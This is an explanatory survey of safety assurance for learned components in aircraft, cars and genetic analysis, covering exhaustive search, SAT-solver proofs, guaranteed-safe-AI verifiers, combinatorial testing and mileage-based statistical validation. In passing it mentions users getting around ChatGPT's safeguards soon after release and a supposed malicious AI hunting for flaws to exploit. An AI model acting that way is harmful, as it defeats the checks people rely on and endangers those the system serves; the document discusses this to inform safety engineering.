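# Safety of statistical AI in avionics, autonomous driving and bioinformatics: incomplete search, unexpected behaviour and avoidable harm

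## Learned components, and the difference between incomplete and complete search

Statistical AI is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. It includes most machine learning. In aircraft, cars and biological analysis, it is usually a learned component, which is one part of a larger system of otherwise conventional software and hardware. An example is the object detector that processes images from a car's camera.

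Engineers disagree about how to keep learned components from doing harm. Some think harm occurs because developers search only part of the space of dangerous cases, and that checking every case before use would prevent it. Others rely on large statistical tests and records of past operation, or prefer a runtime monitor, a simpler system that checks the component's behaviour during use and overrides the component when it crosses a limit. Much of the disagreement is about what a search can prove and what exactly developers would search.

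The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how training works for a vision network. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm changes them so as to lower the "loss", a score for the mistakes the network makes on labelled example images: a pedestrian it fails to detect, a lorry it labels as a bus, a box it draws in the wrong place. The algorithm rarely gets the loss down to zero. Even if it did, zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about the next image the camera takes. (Statisticians do have theorems that bound the loss on new images, but they rest on assumptions that practice violates.)

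In avionics, some experimental collision avoidance systems use a small neural network that takes in a few numbers about a nearby aircraft, such as its distance, bearing and speed, and outputs one of a few pieces of advice, such as to turn gently left. A car's object detector takes in an image, which may be millions of pixel values, and outputs boxes with labels such as "cyclist", "van" or "stop sign". Other software then plans a path around the boxes. In bioinformatics, a program called a variant caller works on DNA that a sequencing machine has read in short, overlapping fragments with some errors. It separates real differences between the patient's DNA and a reference genome from the machine's reading errors at each position. If it misses a real difference, a doctor may miss a diagnosis.

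### What a search can prove

A complete (or exhaustive) search covers every case in a stated space, one by one or in groups, so finding nothing proves that the target is absent. An incomplete search may find the target but cannot prove its absence. The proof from a complete search holds only for the stated space, so a complete search of daytime scenes proves nothing about night scenes.

Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, illustrate the difference with a small puzzle. The task is to colour each of the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c all have the same colour. For instance, 1, 2 and 3 must not all be red, because 1 + 2 = 3. There are sixteen such sums and 2⁹ = 512 colourings. The puzzle has a solution if the numbers stop at 8, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue, but it has none when 9 is included.

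To prove that, a solver does not have to look at 512 colourings. It can fix the colours of two or three numbers and follow the consequences. Say 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. With 2 and 4 red, 6 has to be blue. That makes 7 red (1 + 6 = 7) and 9 red (3 + 6 = 9), and now 2 + 7 = 9 is red throughout. Every colouring with 1 and 3 blue therefore fails, and there are 128 of those. Two more groups take care of all the other colourings in which 1 is blue:

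| Colours fixed at the start | Colours that follow | Sum that breaks the rule | Colourings ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 blue | 2 red, 4 red, 6 blue, 7 red, 9 red | 2 + 7 = 9, all red | 128 |
| 1 and 5 blue, 3 red | 4 red, 6 red, 2 blue, 7 red | 3 + 4 = 7, all red | 64 |
| 1 blue, 3 and 5 red | 2 blue, 8 blue, 6 red, 9 red | 3 + 6 = 9, all red | 64 |

Swapping red and blue gives three more groups, for the colourings in which 1 is red. Six cases therefore cover all 512, and Heule and Kullmann mention that four are enough.

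Local search, by contrast, starts from a full colouring and keeps changing it to try to remove the clashes. It can succeed on the numbers 1 to 8, but on 1 to 9 it would run until someone stopped it, without showing whether a solution exists. Random sampling has the same weakness. Of the 256 colourings of 1 to 8, exactly two work, the one above and its mirror image, so fifty colourings drawn at random will miss both about two times in three. The result is then the same as for 1 to 9, with fifty tries and no solution. Checking all 512 colourings of 1 to 9 would also be a complete search, but a slower one.

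On bigger problems the difference in computing time becomes enormous. Heule and Kullmann also worked on a version of the puzzle with squares, in which a, b and c may not all have the same colour if a² + b² = c². Local search needs about one minute of processor time to find a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. Proving that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 took more than 40,000 processor-hours, even with reasoning about groups of colourings, which was necessary because no computer could check all 2⁷⁸²⁵ one by one.

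Replacing "valid colouring" with "dangerous case" turns the puzzle into a safety check. Heule and Kullmann argue from such proofs that complex systems in aviation and elsewhere need proofs too. They compare searching for a bug in a hardware design to searching for a valid colouring. The rule about sums corresponds to the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A counterexample is a concrete case in which the system breaks its specification.

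Programmers of ordinary software can compare what the program does with a written account of what it should do. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that developers of learned components often have only an implicit specification, which lies in their choice of data and training objective. A complete search for violations needs a written rule, and it can prove only that the component obeys that rule, not that the rule is a good one.

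### Two places where search can fall short

Search can be incomplete inside the system itself. Many programs look for the best answer among far more candidates than they can examine, so they use a heuristic, a rule of thumb for skipping most of them. A car's path planner may score a few hundred possible paths and miss the one that would have avoided a collision. Training a neural network is also a search of this kind, through possible values for its parameters.

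Polygenic risk scores in genetics are another example. They add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of disease. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variants' effects are hard to separate in the data, and the usual procedure uses a heuristic to pick one variant from each cluster. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) describes 1,000 such scores that used different variants and differed in how well they carried over to a new population. A more thorough search might not have helped, because if many choices fit the data about equally well, searching the same data harder does not show which of them will work in a new population.

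Search can also be incomplete in testing, when dangerous cases exist that nobody tried. Testers usually begin from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, for example dry motorways in daylight. They divide that domain into cells (rain or dry, day or night, pedestrian or no pedestrian) and report coverage, the share of cells in which they ran at least one test. The search can be incomplete even at full coverage, because one test in the cell "night, rain, pedestrian" leaves every other wet night with a pedestrian untried. Some situations are so rare that ordinary testing or driving is unlikely to meet them, and these may not even have a cell.

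Fixing incomplete search in the planner does little to fix it in testing, and vice versa. A car whose planner examines every possible path and picks the best will still hit a cyclist whom the detector missed. Very thorough testing can reveal that a planner overlooks safe paths, but somebody then has to build a better planner.

How much a test has to cover also depends on the kind of requirement. An open-loop property concerns a single output for a given input. For example, if another aircraft is close and dead ahead, the component must not advise holding course. A closed-loop property concerns what happens over time as the component acts and the world responds, for example that the two aircraft must never come within a set distance of each other. To test a closed-loop property, the tester has to follow whole sequences of events, because each piece of advice changes the next input.

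Driving researchers know this problem well because they can test a driving model in two ways. The easier way is to measure how far its planned path strays from the one the human driver took in a recording. The other, which takes more resources, is to let it drive in a simulator. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a comparison of five driving models, VAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove best in simulation, with a success rate of 47%. Both kinds of test ranked the same model worst. One reason they can disagree, according to *LaWanle* (2026), is that a model trained to copy human drivers compounds its errors once it has strayed into positions the human never got into. A recording always puts the car back where the human had it, so those errors can't build up.

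### Why learned components behave unexpectedly

The most familiar cause is a change in conditions. The National Academies warn against relying on a learned model when its inputs fall outside the range covered by its training data. For images, that range is hard to define because every image is far from every other in raw pixels. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, collected examples from the driverless cars of the time: lane markings partly covered by snow, a traffic sign behind a branch, and a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash. Engineers tended to respond that the network needed more examples of the troublesome condition. Cummings doubted how far this approach could go, since each new sensor and each new condition requires more data. Kroll and Berzins argue more generally that a real physical environment usually has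 unlimited possibilities, so no practical dataset can contain them all.

Driving models also do better in places they were trained on. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared models trained on the usual split of the data with models trained on a split that separates training from testing by location. With the usual split, the driving score was about 6 points higher for the model DiffusionDrive and about 4 points higher for another model, LTF. Nearly all of the advantage came from places where the training data included a drive. Elsewhere, the advantage was less than a point for DiffusionDrive, and LTF did worse with the usual split. A developer who relies only on the usual test score would overrate how well these models handle new streets.

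Learned components also pick up accidental cues, which are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but have no lasting connection to it. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes two examples. Surgeons mark suspicious moles with ink, and a skin-cancer classifier can learn to respond to the ink. Models that predict kidney injury from hospital records rely to varying degrees on the patient's physiology and on traces of how the hospital operates. As long as the hospital keeps its routines, relying on those traces may do no visible damage, and it will improve the model's score when tested on more patients from the same hospital.

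A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on data set aside for testing. The random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the training examples, may alone determine which model the developer gets. D'Amour and Heller describe fifty image classifiers trained identically except for the seed. The classifiers' scores were almost equal on the standard test but varied more on blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images, in some tests by orders of magnitude. Networks that detect eye disease showed a milder form of this when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. So a training procedure with no identifiable fault can still produce a model that performs badly in the clinic.

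The effect persists in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times, changing only the seed. The six versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection of speech. The version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the varied ones. A version of the model four times as large showed the same pattern, though less strongly (0.06 points against 2.66, over three runs). Speech recognition is very different from avionics. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence researchers need to call one model better than another.

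More testing of the usual sort would not have exposed the bad version; someone had to think of trying different speech, which is awkward for the argument about search. Ginjala and colleagues could have tested on every familiar recording, and the six would still have looked about the same.

Even within one narrow kind of task, a component can handle one case and fail on a nearly identical one. The best current measurements of this come from general-purpose language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs without steam or saying which way an arrow points. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a test of consistency, which required all sixteen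 answers to be correct across four tries at each of the four variants.

Some drop is inevitable when all sixteen answers have to be right. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. A tester who had picked one of those three would probably have passed most of the models.

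About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, which are also a concern for cars that use cameras. The error rates do not transfer directly to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while the test was being written. Single human raters got 90.8% of the original question in each family right. A language model also usually draws its answers partly at random, whereas a car's detector normally gives the same output for the same image. The questions that fail every time are therefore the relevant ones for a detector. Those failures occur at fixed points in the space of inputs, so a search could in principle find them.

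### When harm counts as avoidable

The National Academies use "harm" to mean injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so engineers, regulators and the public have to decide how much they will tolerate.

Avoidable harm is harm that a feasible analysis before use would have prevented. The term needs a definition because almost any accident looks avoidable afterwards. Finding a fault after an accident is not enough to show that the harm was avoidable. Someone must have been able to state, before use, the requirement that the system broke and a space of cases that includes the accident. The analysis must have been feasible with the methods and computers of the day, at a cost that a developer could afford. Its result would also have had to lead to a change, because finding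 a counterexample does not prevent harm by itself. These conditions have to be shown case by case.

Suppose two aircraft collide because a network advised a left turn when only a right turn was safe. The inputs are a few numbers with known ranges and the requirement is easy to write down, so it is plausible that a complete search would have caught the fault, and investigators can run one to find out. Now suppose a car drives past a stop sign that is half covered by a branch. A complete search for that failure needs a definition of which arrays of pixels show a half-covered stop sign, and nobody has one. But an incomplete search using a few hundred photographs of overgrown signs might well have exposed the problem, in which case the harm was avoidable. Finally, suppose a laboratory misses a disease-causing variant because the sequencing machine never read that stretch of the patient's DNA.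 No search through the variant caller's possible inputs would have recovered the missing stretch, but a rule requiring the laboratory to sequence unread stretches again might have.

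## The case for exhaustive analysis before use

Supporters of exhaustive analysis before use argue as follows:

1. Anyone can confirm a fault by running the case in which it appeared. To establish that a system has no faults of some kind, somebody needs a complete search.
2. Tests only sample the cases, so a system can pass all of them and still have faults.
3. In an aircraft, a car or a hospital, one missed case can kill.
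4. Developers should therefore analyse the whole stated space wherever that is feasible.

Heule and Kullmann make the first point about security holes in programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second with ChatGPT. Evaluators spent months on it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The third premise is true, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own, because the harm from a missed case also depends on how often the case comes up. Rare cases add up across a fleet. If one car encounters some situation once in a million hours of driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day will encounter it about every ten days. Attackers can also make a rare case common. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that a powerful and malicious AI would look for any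 flaw and exploit it. This reason is stronger for hacking than for ordinary accidents, because hazards such as fog and potholes aren't aimed at a system's flaws.

The words "wherever that is feasible" also leave a lot open. What is feasible depends largely on the programs that carry out complete searches.

### How a solver proves that no case exists

The best known of these programs are SAT solvers (short for "satisfiability"). A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Each condition, called a clause, lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. In the puzzle of colouring the numbers 1 to 9, each of the 16 sums gives two clauses, making 32 in all. For 1 + 2 = 3, the clauses are "at least one of 1, 2 and 3 is red" and "at least one of them is blue".

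Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which cycles through three phases. In the "simplify" phase, the solver looks for clauses in which every alternative but one has failed, and makes the remaining one true. It repeats this until nothing more follows or until some clause has no alternatives left, which is a conflict. If there is no conflict, the solver moves to "decide", where it uses a heuristic to choose a variable and its value. If there is a conflict, it moves to "learn", where it traces the conflict back to the decisions that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and undoes as many of those decisions as it needs to.

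On the numbers 1 to 9, no colours are forced at first, so the solver decides to make 1 blue. This forces nothing, so it decides to make 3 blue as well. That sets off the chain of forced colours that ends with 2, 7 and 9 all red. The solver learns the clause "1 or 3 is red" and drops its second decision. Since 1 is still blue, the new clause forces 3 to be red.

The solver then tries blue for 5, runs into another conflict and learns "1 or 5 is red". With 1 blue, 3 and 5 must now both be red, which leads to a conflict without any further decision, so the solver learns "1 is red". By the same reasoning with the colours swapped, it learns that 3 is blue and that 5 is blue. It then reaches a conflict with no decision left to undo, which proves that no valid colouring exists.

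Learned clauses save work because they hold everywhere in the search. Once the solver has learned "1 or 3 is red", it can skip every colouring in which both are blue. The usual heuristic favours variables that took part in recent conflicts, which tends to produce short proofs. Solvers can now handle lists of millions of clauses.

Engineers use the same method on machines. In bounded model checking, they describe how a machine can move between states, then use the solver to look for a sequence of, for example, twenty steps that ends in a forbidden state. If the solver proves that there is none, the machine is safe for twenty steps but may not be safe after that. Heule and Kullmann report that SAT solving has transformed the verification of computer hardware and that engineers also use it to prove the safety of railway systems. They admit, however, that nobody can tell in advance whether a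 solver will finish a given problem. A developer may therefore have to run a complete search to find out whether it is feasible.

### Certificates that a small program can check

If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it against the clauses. If it reports that there is none, users have to trust a complicated program whose many optimizations might contain bugs. The solver can instead output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. This works better than proving the solver itself correct, because the solvers that researchers have verified are too slow for most practical uses.

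The certificate is essentially the list of learned clauses, in order. For each clause, the checker assumes it is false and runs only the simplify phase. For "1 or 3 is red", it colours 1 and 3 blue, follows the forced colours and reaches a conflict, so the clause must hold. The checker then adds the clause to the list before checking the next. It needs no heuristics and makes no decisions, so its code can be short. Six learned clauses, including the final contradiction, are enough to certify the puzzle.

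The certificate for the version with squares takes up 200 terabytes. Researchers checked it with a program that they had proved correct. In earlier work, mathematicians looked for the smallest n for which every red and blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains six evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. They found the answer, 1,132, after several months of computing on clusters and special hardware, but the computation produced no certificate. Heule and Kullmann point out that without one, nobody can confirm that the computation covered the whole search space.

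No human can read the 200-terabyte proof. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*, Heule recalls that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called it "the most disgusting proof ever". Heule replies that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust. For safety and security, Heule and Kullmann hold that "knowledge is more important than understanding", provided that people can trust the answers. If no dangerous case exists, an airline passenger is equally safe whether or not any engineer can follow why.

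But understanding why a design is safe matters when something changes, because it lets an engineer judge whether the design will still be safe with, for example, a new sensor. An unreadable proof gives little help with that. Checking a certificate helps somewhat, because it also shows which of the original clauses the proof used. For hardware these are often few, so engineers learn that large parts of the circuit were irrelevant to the safety property.

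A certificate also covers only the clauses. If somebody mistranslated the machine into clauses, the proof is valid but concerns a different machine. Heule raises the same worry about language models that translate problems for solvers.

### Proofs for systems that learn

The "verified AI" research programme aims to provide mathematical assurances about learned components and the systems around them. A verifier takes a formal model of the system, a formal model of its environment, and a formal specification. It either confirms that the system meets the specification in that environment or returns a counterexample.

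In a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, the system consists of the camera, the network that detects objects, the brake controller and the car itself. The environment includes the road, the weather and everyone else on the road. The specification might be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from whatever is in front of it. The system, environment and specification are all hard to write down. A precise specification for the detector alone would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

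To get around this, Dalrymple and colleagues follow Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues in recommending that engineers specify the whole system instead of the component. The minimum distance is easy to define, and engineers can use it to work out which of the detector's mistakes matter. For example, missing a pedestrian on the pavement 200 metres away may not affect the distance, while missing one 20 metres ahead in the car's lane may cause a collision. The drawback is that the proof now depends on a model of the road, whereas a proof about the detector's outputs alone (if anyone could write the specification) would not.

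Tegmark and Omohundro want to go much further and build hardware that runs a program only after checking a proof that the program meets a specification. One of their examples is a plane that cannot fly into buildings. AI would write the program and the proof, but not the checker, which can be tiny. They mention a 300-line Python program that can check proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a false proof would fail the check.

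They do not expect the final programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. A network would discover a method from data, and other AI tools would then turn the method into ordinary code. That is easy enough to imagine for a collision avoidance network with a few inputs, but harder for one that recognises cyclists. Programmers turned to learning for such tasks because they could not write the code themselves.

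Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a safe system must have a proof of its safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right for a computer that the axioms describe exactly. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and the proof could be far too long to find or store. So a failed attempt to find one is not good evidence that the system is dangerous.

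In 2023, they conceded that AI could not yet produce these proofs automatically. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, so the specification and the model of the environment are now the more likely obstacles.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia, accept a wider range of guarantees. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has the same three ingredients under slightly different names: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check. Ordinary tests rank near the bottom, and programs that keep generating new inputs to provoke failures rank in the middle. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit, not necessarily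 zero, on the probability of failure.

Proponents of exhaustive analysis compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports calculation over trial and error, but not necessarily exhaustive search, because bridge engineers calculate for the worst loads they expect and add a safety margin rather than examine every possible load.

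### Covering every small combination

Combinatorial testing is a compromise between sampling and proof. It covers every combination of settings of any t conditions, where t is a small number such as 2 or 3, but it does not cover every case.

Suppose a tester describes road scenes by ten yes-or-no conditions: night, rain, fog, hill, bend, junction, roadworks, pedestrian, cyclist and parked van. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But there are only 45 ways to choose two conditions, and each pair has four settings (both present, both absent, or just one of the two), which makes 180 pairs of settings. A single test covers 45 of them at once, so a few well-chosen tests can cover them all. Six are enough:

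| Test | Conditions present (all others absent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Night, rain, fog, hill, bend, junction |
| 3 | Night, rain, fog, roadworks, pedestrian, cyclist |
| 4 | Night, hill, bend, roadworks, pedestrian, parked van |
| 5 | Rain, hill, junction, roadworks, cyclist, parked van |
| 6 | Fog, bend, junction, pedestrian, cyclist, parked van |

For example, test 3 has rain with a pedestrian, test 2 has rain without one, test 4 has a pedestrian without rain, and test 1 has neither. But no test combines night, rain and a parked van. If the car fails only when all three are present, these six tests will miss the failure. To catch every such failure, the tester has to cover all 960 settings of three conditions, which takes twelve tests.

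To test every combination of values for any t conditions, the number of settings to cover is C(k, t) × vᵗ, where k is the total number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take, and C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k conditions. With 20 conditions of ten values each, a complete search would need 10²⁰ tests, while about 20,000 would cover every combination of values for any four conditions.

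Whether this is good enough depends on how many conditions real failures involve. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for handling scientific data. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a single condition triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two conditions accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%.

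Over 15 years, manufacturers recalled 342 medical devices because of software problems, and 109 of the records had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of conditions would have exposed 97% of those faults, and the most complex one occurred only when four conditions were combined. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six. Even the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket needed only one condition, a horizontal speed greater than its predecessor's.

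Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs of conditions may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. In the planning program that ran NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, testing all pairs found more than 80% of two kinds of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface. NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, describes tests of all combinations of four to six conditions as "effectively exhaustive" on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but concedes that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

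All of these figures come from conventional software, where a typical fault sits in a line of code that runs only when, say, the pressure is low and the volume is high. Tests that cover the combinations will run that line. A neural network has no such line, and like the language models on the spatial puzzles, it may handle one scene with night, rain and a parked van but fail on another with the same three features. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, which includes all steering software.

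The method is attractive for learned components partly because the usual alternative does not work for them. Testers of critical aviation software have to exercise the decisions in its code, but Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that even perfect coverage of the code reveals little about how a neural network responds to rare inputs. They propose measuring coverage of the inputs instead. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applied this idea to images of handwritten digits, using combinatorial coverage to choose harder test sets and to choose training sets that made models more robust. These results are encouraging, but they are not evidence that failures of learned components involve only a few conditions.

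### When the model of the world is wrong

Critics of provable safety object that the real world does not come with a complete set of rules, so a proof can cover only a model of it, which may be wrong. Engineers might prove that a Mars lander's software will never crash, but the lander can still hit a rock or lose its parachute. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more extreme version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that even a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

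The objection is strongest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. To do that, the system would need a model that predicts what the sequence could do inside a human body, which is far beyond present biology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

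Advocates of exhaustive analysis argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that others can challenge them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing needs no assumptions, but tests and proofs rely on different ones. A test drive in the rain uses real rain and a real camera, so the tester has to assume only that future roads will be similar. A proof about the same car needs a description of how rain affects the camera, and that description can be wrong from the first day.

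Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees that the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a collision avoidance system that gives advice once a second, with ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 99.6% for one hour (3,600 steps) but only about 70% for a hundred hours, even though the proof is correct in both cases. Exhaustive analysis therefore still needs statistical evidence, because the only way to estimate ε is to compare the model with what happens in real flights.

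Engineers can also make the model deliberately broad. They can allow other drivers to do anything within a certain range, rather than predict what each will do, and prove that the car is safe in every case. No design is safe against drivers who swerve into the car without warning, so the proof fails unless the range excludes them, and the guarantee then does not apply when one appears. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add monitors that check during use whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that brings the car to a safe state if they do not.

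Narrower safety claims also require less modelling. For DNA, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The proof would need an accurate description of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body. It would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

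## The case for statistical testing and operating records

A proof about a car's safety covers only the situations that the proof's model of the road allows. Advocates of statistical testing argue that nobody can list everything that may happen on a public road, so developers should test cars there and count how often harm results.

A second argument for statistical testing applies even when the model is perfect. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many settings a failure is almost always possible, since any car can meet a driver who swerves into it without warning. A complete search would therefore find that collisions are possible for good and bad designs alike, even though the bad designs crash more often. On this view, safety is a rate of harm, which people measure by counting harmful events.

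Counting harms also needs very little specification. For example, counting injured pedestrians doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels. But the worst harms are rare, so counting them takes a great deal of driving.

### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of killing someone in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). When n is 3/p, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. A developer whose car has driven 3/p miles without a death can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below p. For 99% confidence, the distance is about 4.6/p miles.

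ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, uses the same formula to set test distances, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. If the car does something hazardous during the test, its developers may have to modify it and restart the test. They can't extend the test instead, because that would make an unsafe car more likely to pass.

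Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this arithmetic to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for injuries and crashes, and for two harder questions, all at 95% confidence:

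| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than this, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

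The second row is much larger because testers have to observe failures to estimate how often they happen. Chance alone makes a count of 96 deaths vary by about 20% either way, so testers who want that precision have to wait for about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

The distance in the third row depends on how much better the car is than human drivers. Showing that its death rate is only 5% lower takes 215 billion miles. Showing a much larger improvement takes far fewer miles, but the formula becomes unreliable. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that Kalra and Paddock, like some carmakers, relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the figures in the table, which involve dozens of deaths. But for a car that is 80% better, the formula gives about 177 million miles, less than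 the 275 million that even a perfect car would need.

Some engineers think these calculations are too pessimistic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would take 14 years rather than 400 to cover 8.8 billion miles, and less than six months to cover 275 million.

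Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, replies in a message quoted by Chambers (2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a regulator should allow mass operation in the first place. A developer with 100,000 driverless cars on the road already has that permission. A large operating record can therefore show that allowing mass operation was a good decision, but it isn't available when the regulator has to decide.

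### Rates too low to measure in advance

The targets in aviation are much stricter. If a flight system may fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, testing under the rule must cover 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying without a break would need about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

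A popular shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one would take more than 300,000 years of testing to find.

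Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that test flying before certification adds almost nothing to an engineer's prior confidence in a claim of one accident in a billion hours. They thought the other evidence for such claims was inadequate too. Most large airliners have since turned out to have low accident rates, as Strigini notes, but regulators have to judge a new type before it has an operating record.

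Statistical testing is more useful where a system handles many cases quickly. A variant caller examines millions of positions in a single genome. To show that it makes fewer than one error per million positions, a laboratory must test it on about 3 million positions without finding an error. The laboratory must also know the right answer at each position, and the positions must resemble those in future patients.

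### Counting what engineers already know

The 3/p rule uses only a car's mileage. Strigini finds this unrealistic, since nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions first. Bayesian inference can take knowledge of those precautions into account. Before the test, engineers state how probable they think each possible failure rate is, and they then update those probabilities with the results.

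Engineers rarely know enough to give a probability for every possible failure rate. If they fill the gaps with a curve chosen for convenience, they add unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method fills the gaps in whichever way is least favourable to the claim.

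*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which engineers are 90% confident, before any road tests, that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The method requires an assumption about how safe the car is if the engineers' initial belief is wrong, which has a 10% probability. A short test would expose a very dangerous car. The least favourable assumption is therefore that the car is only slightly less safe than a human driver, because it then fails the claim but is hard to distinguish from a good car.

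The odds in favour of the good car therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to slightly more than double them. Over 69 million miles, the good car would almost certainly cause no deaths, while the slightly-too-dangerous one would also cause none about 47% of the time. So 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

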